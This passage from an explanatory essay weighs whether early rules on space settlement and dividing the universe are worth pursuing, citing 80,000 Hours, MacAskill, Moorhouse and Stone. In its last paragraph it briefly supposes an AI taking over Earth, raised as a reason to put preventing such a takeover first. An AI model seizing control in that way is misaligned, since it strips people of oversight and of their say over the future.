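A commenter on the forum post *The most important thing we'll ever do* dismisses the subject because space expansion is a long way off and moral values will adapt as society develops. 80,000 Hours raises more careful versions of this objection. Later events may undo any rules made now, or people may come to understand the problem better, in which case early rules could lock in a worse system than they would have designed later. It adds that shaping the arrival of advanced AI could be much more important, since the fastest kinds of settlement would almost certainly need it and its arrival might put an end to existing governments and their space laws.

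MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some agreements are possible only before an intelligence explosion. Countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but a country that has already won has little reason to. MacAskill expects only a few years to pass between when leaders realise that widespread space settlement is coming and the settlement itself, which would leave little time to negotiate how to divide the universe. He also thinks it helps that the subject is obscure, because there are few experts in space governance to persuade. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, and thinks that fewer than five of them study its very long-term side.

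This reply is convincing if people stay in charge, because an early rule could then stop one country or company from taking everything. It does much less to answer the worry about distraction. If an AI takes over Earth, Ord's clause will have no force, and the effort that went into it might have done more good in preventing the takeover. Stone concedes that space governance matters much less if control of the long-term future has already been settled on Earth. Adding the clause to a treaty already under negotiation would take little enough effort to be worthwhile. A campaign for a new treaty on the galaxies is much harder to justify, because it would compete for the same few diplomats and researchers as agreements on AI itself.
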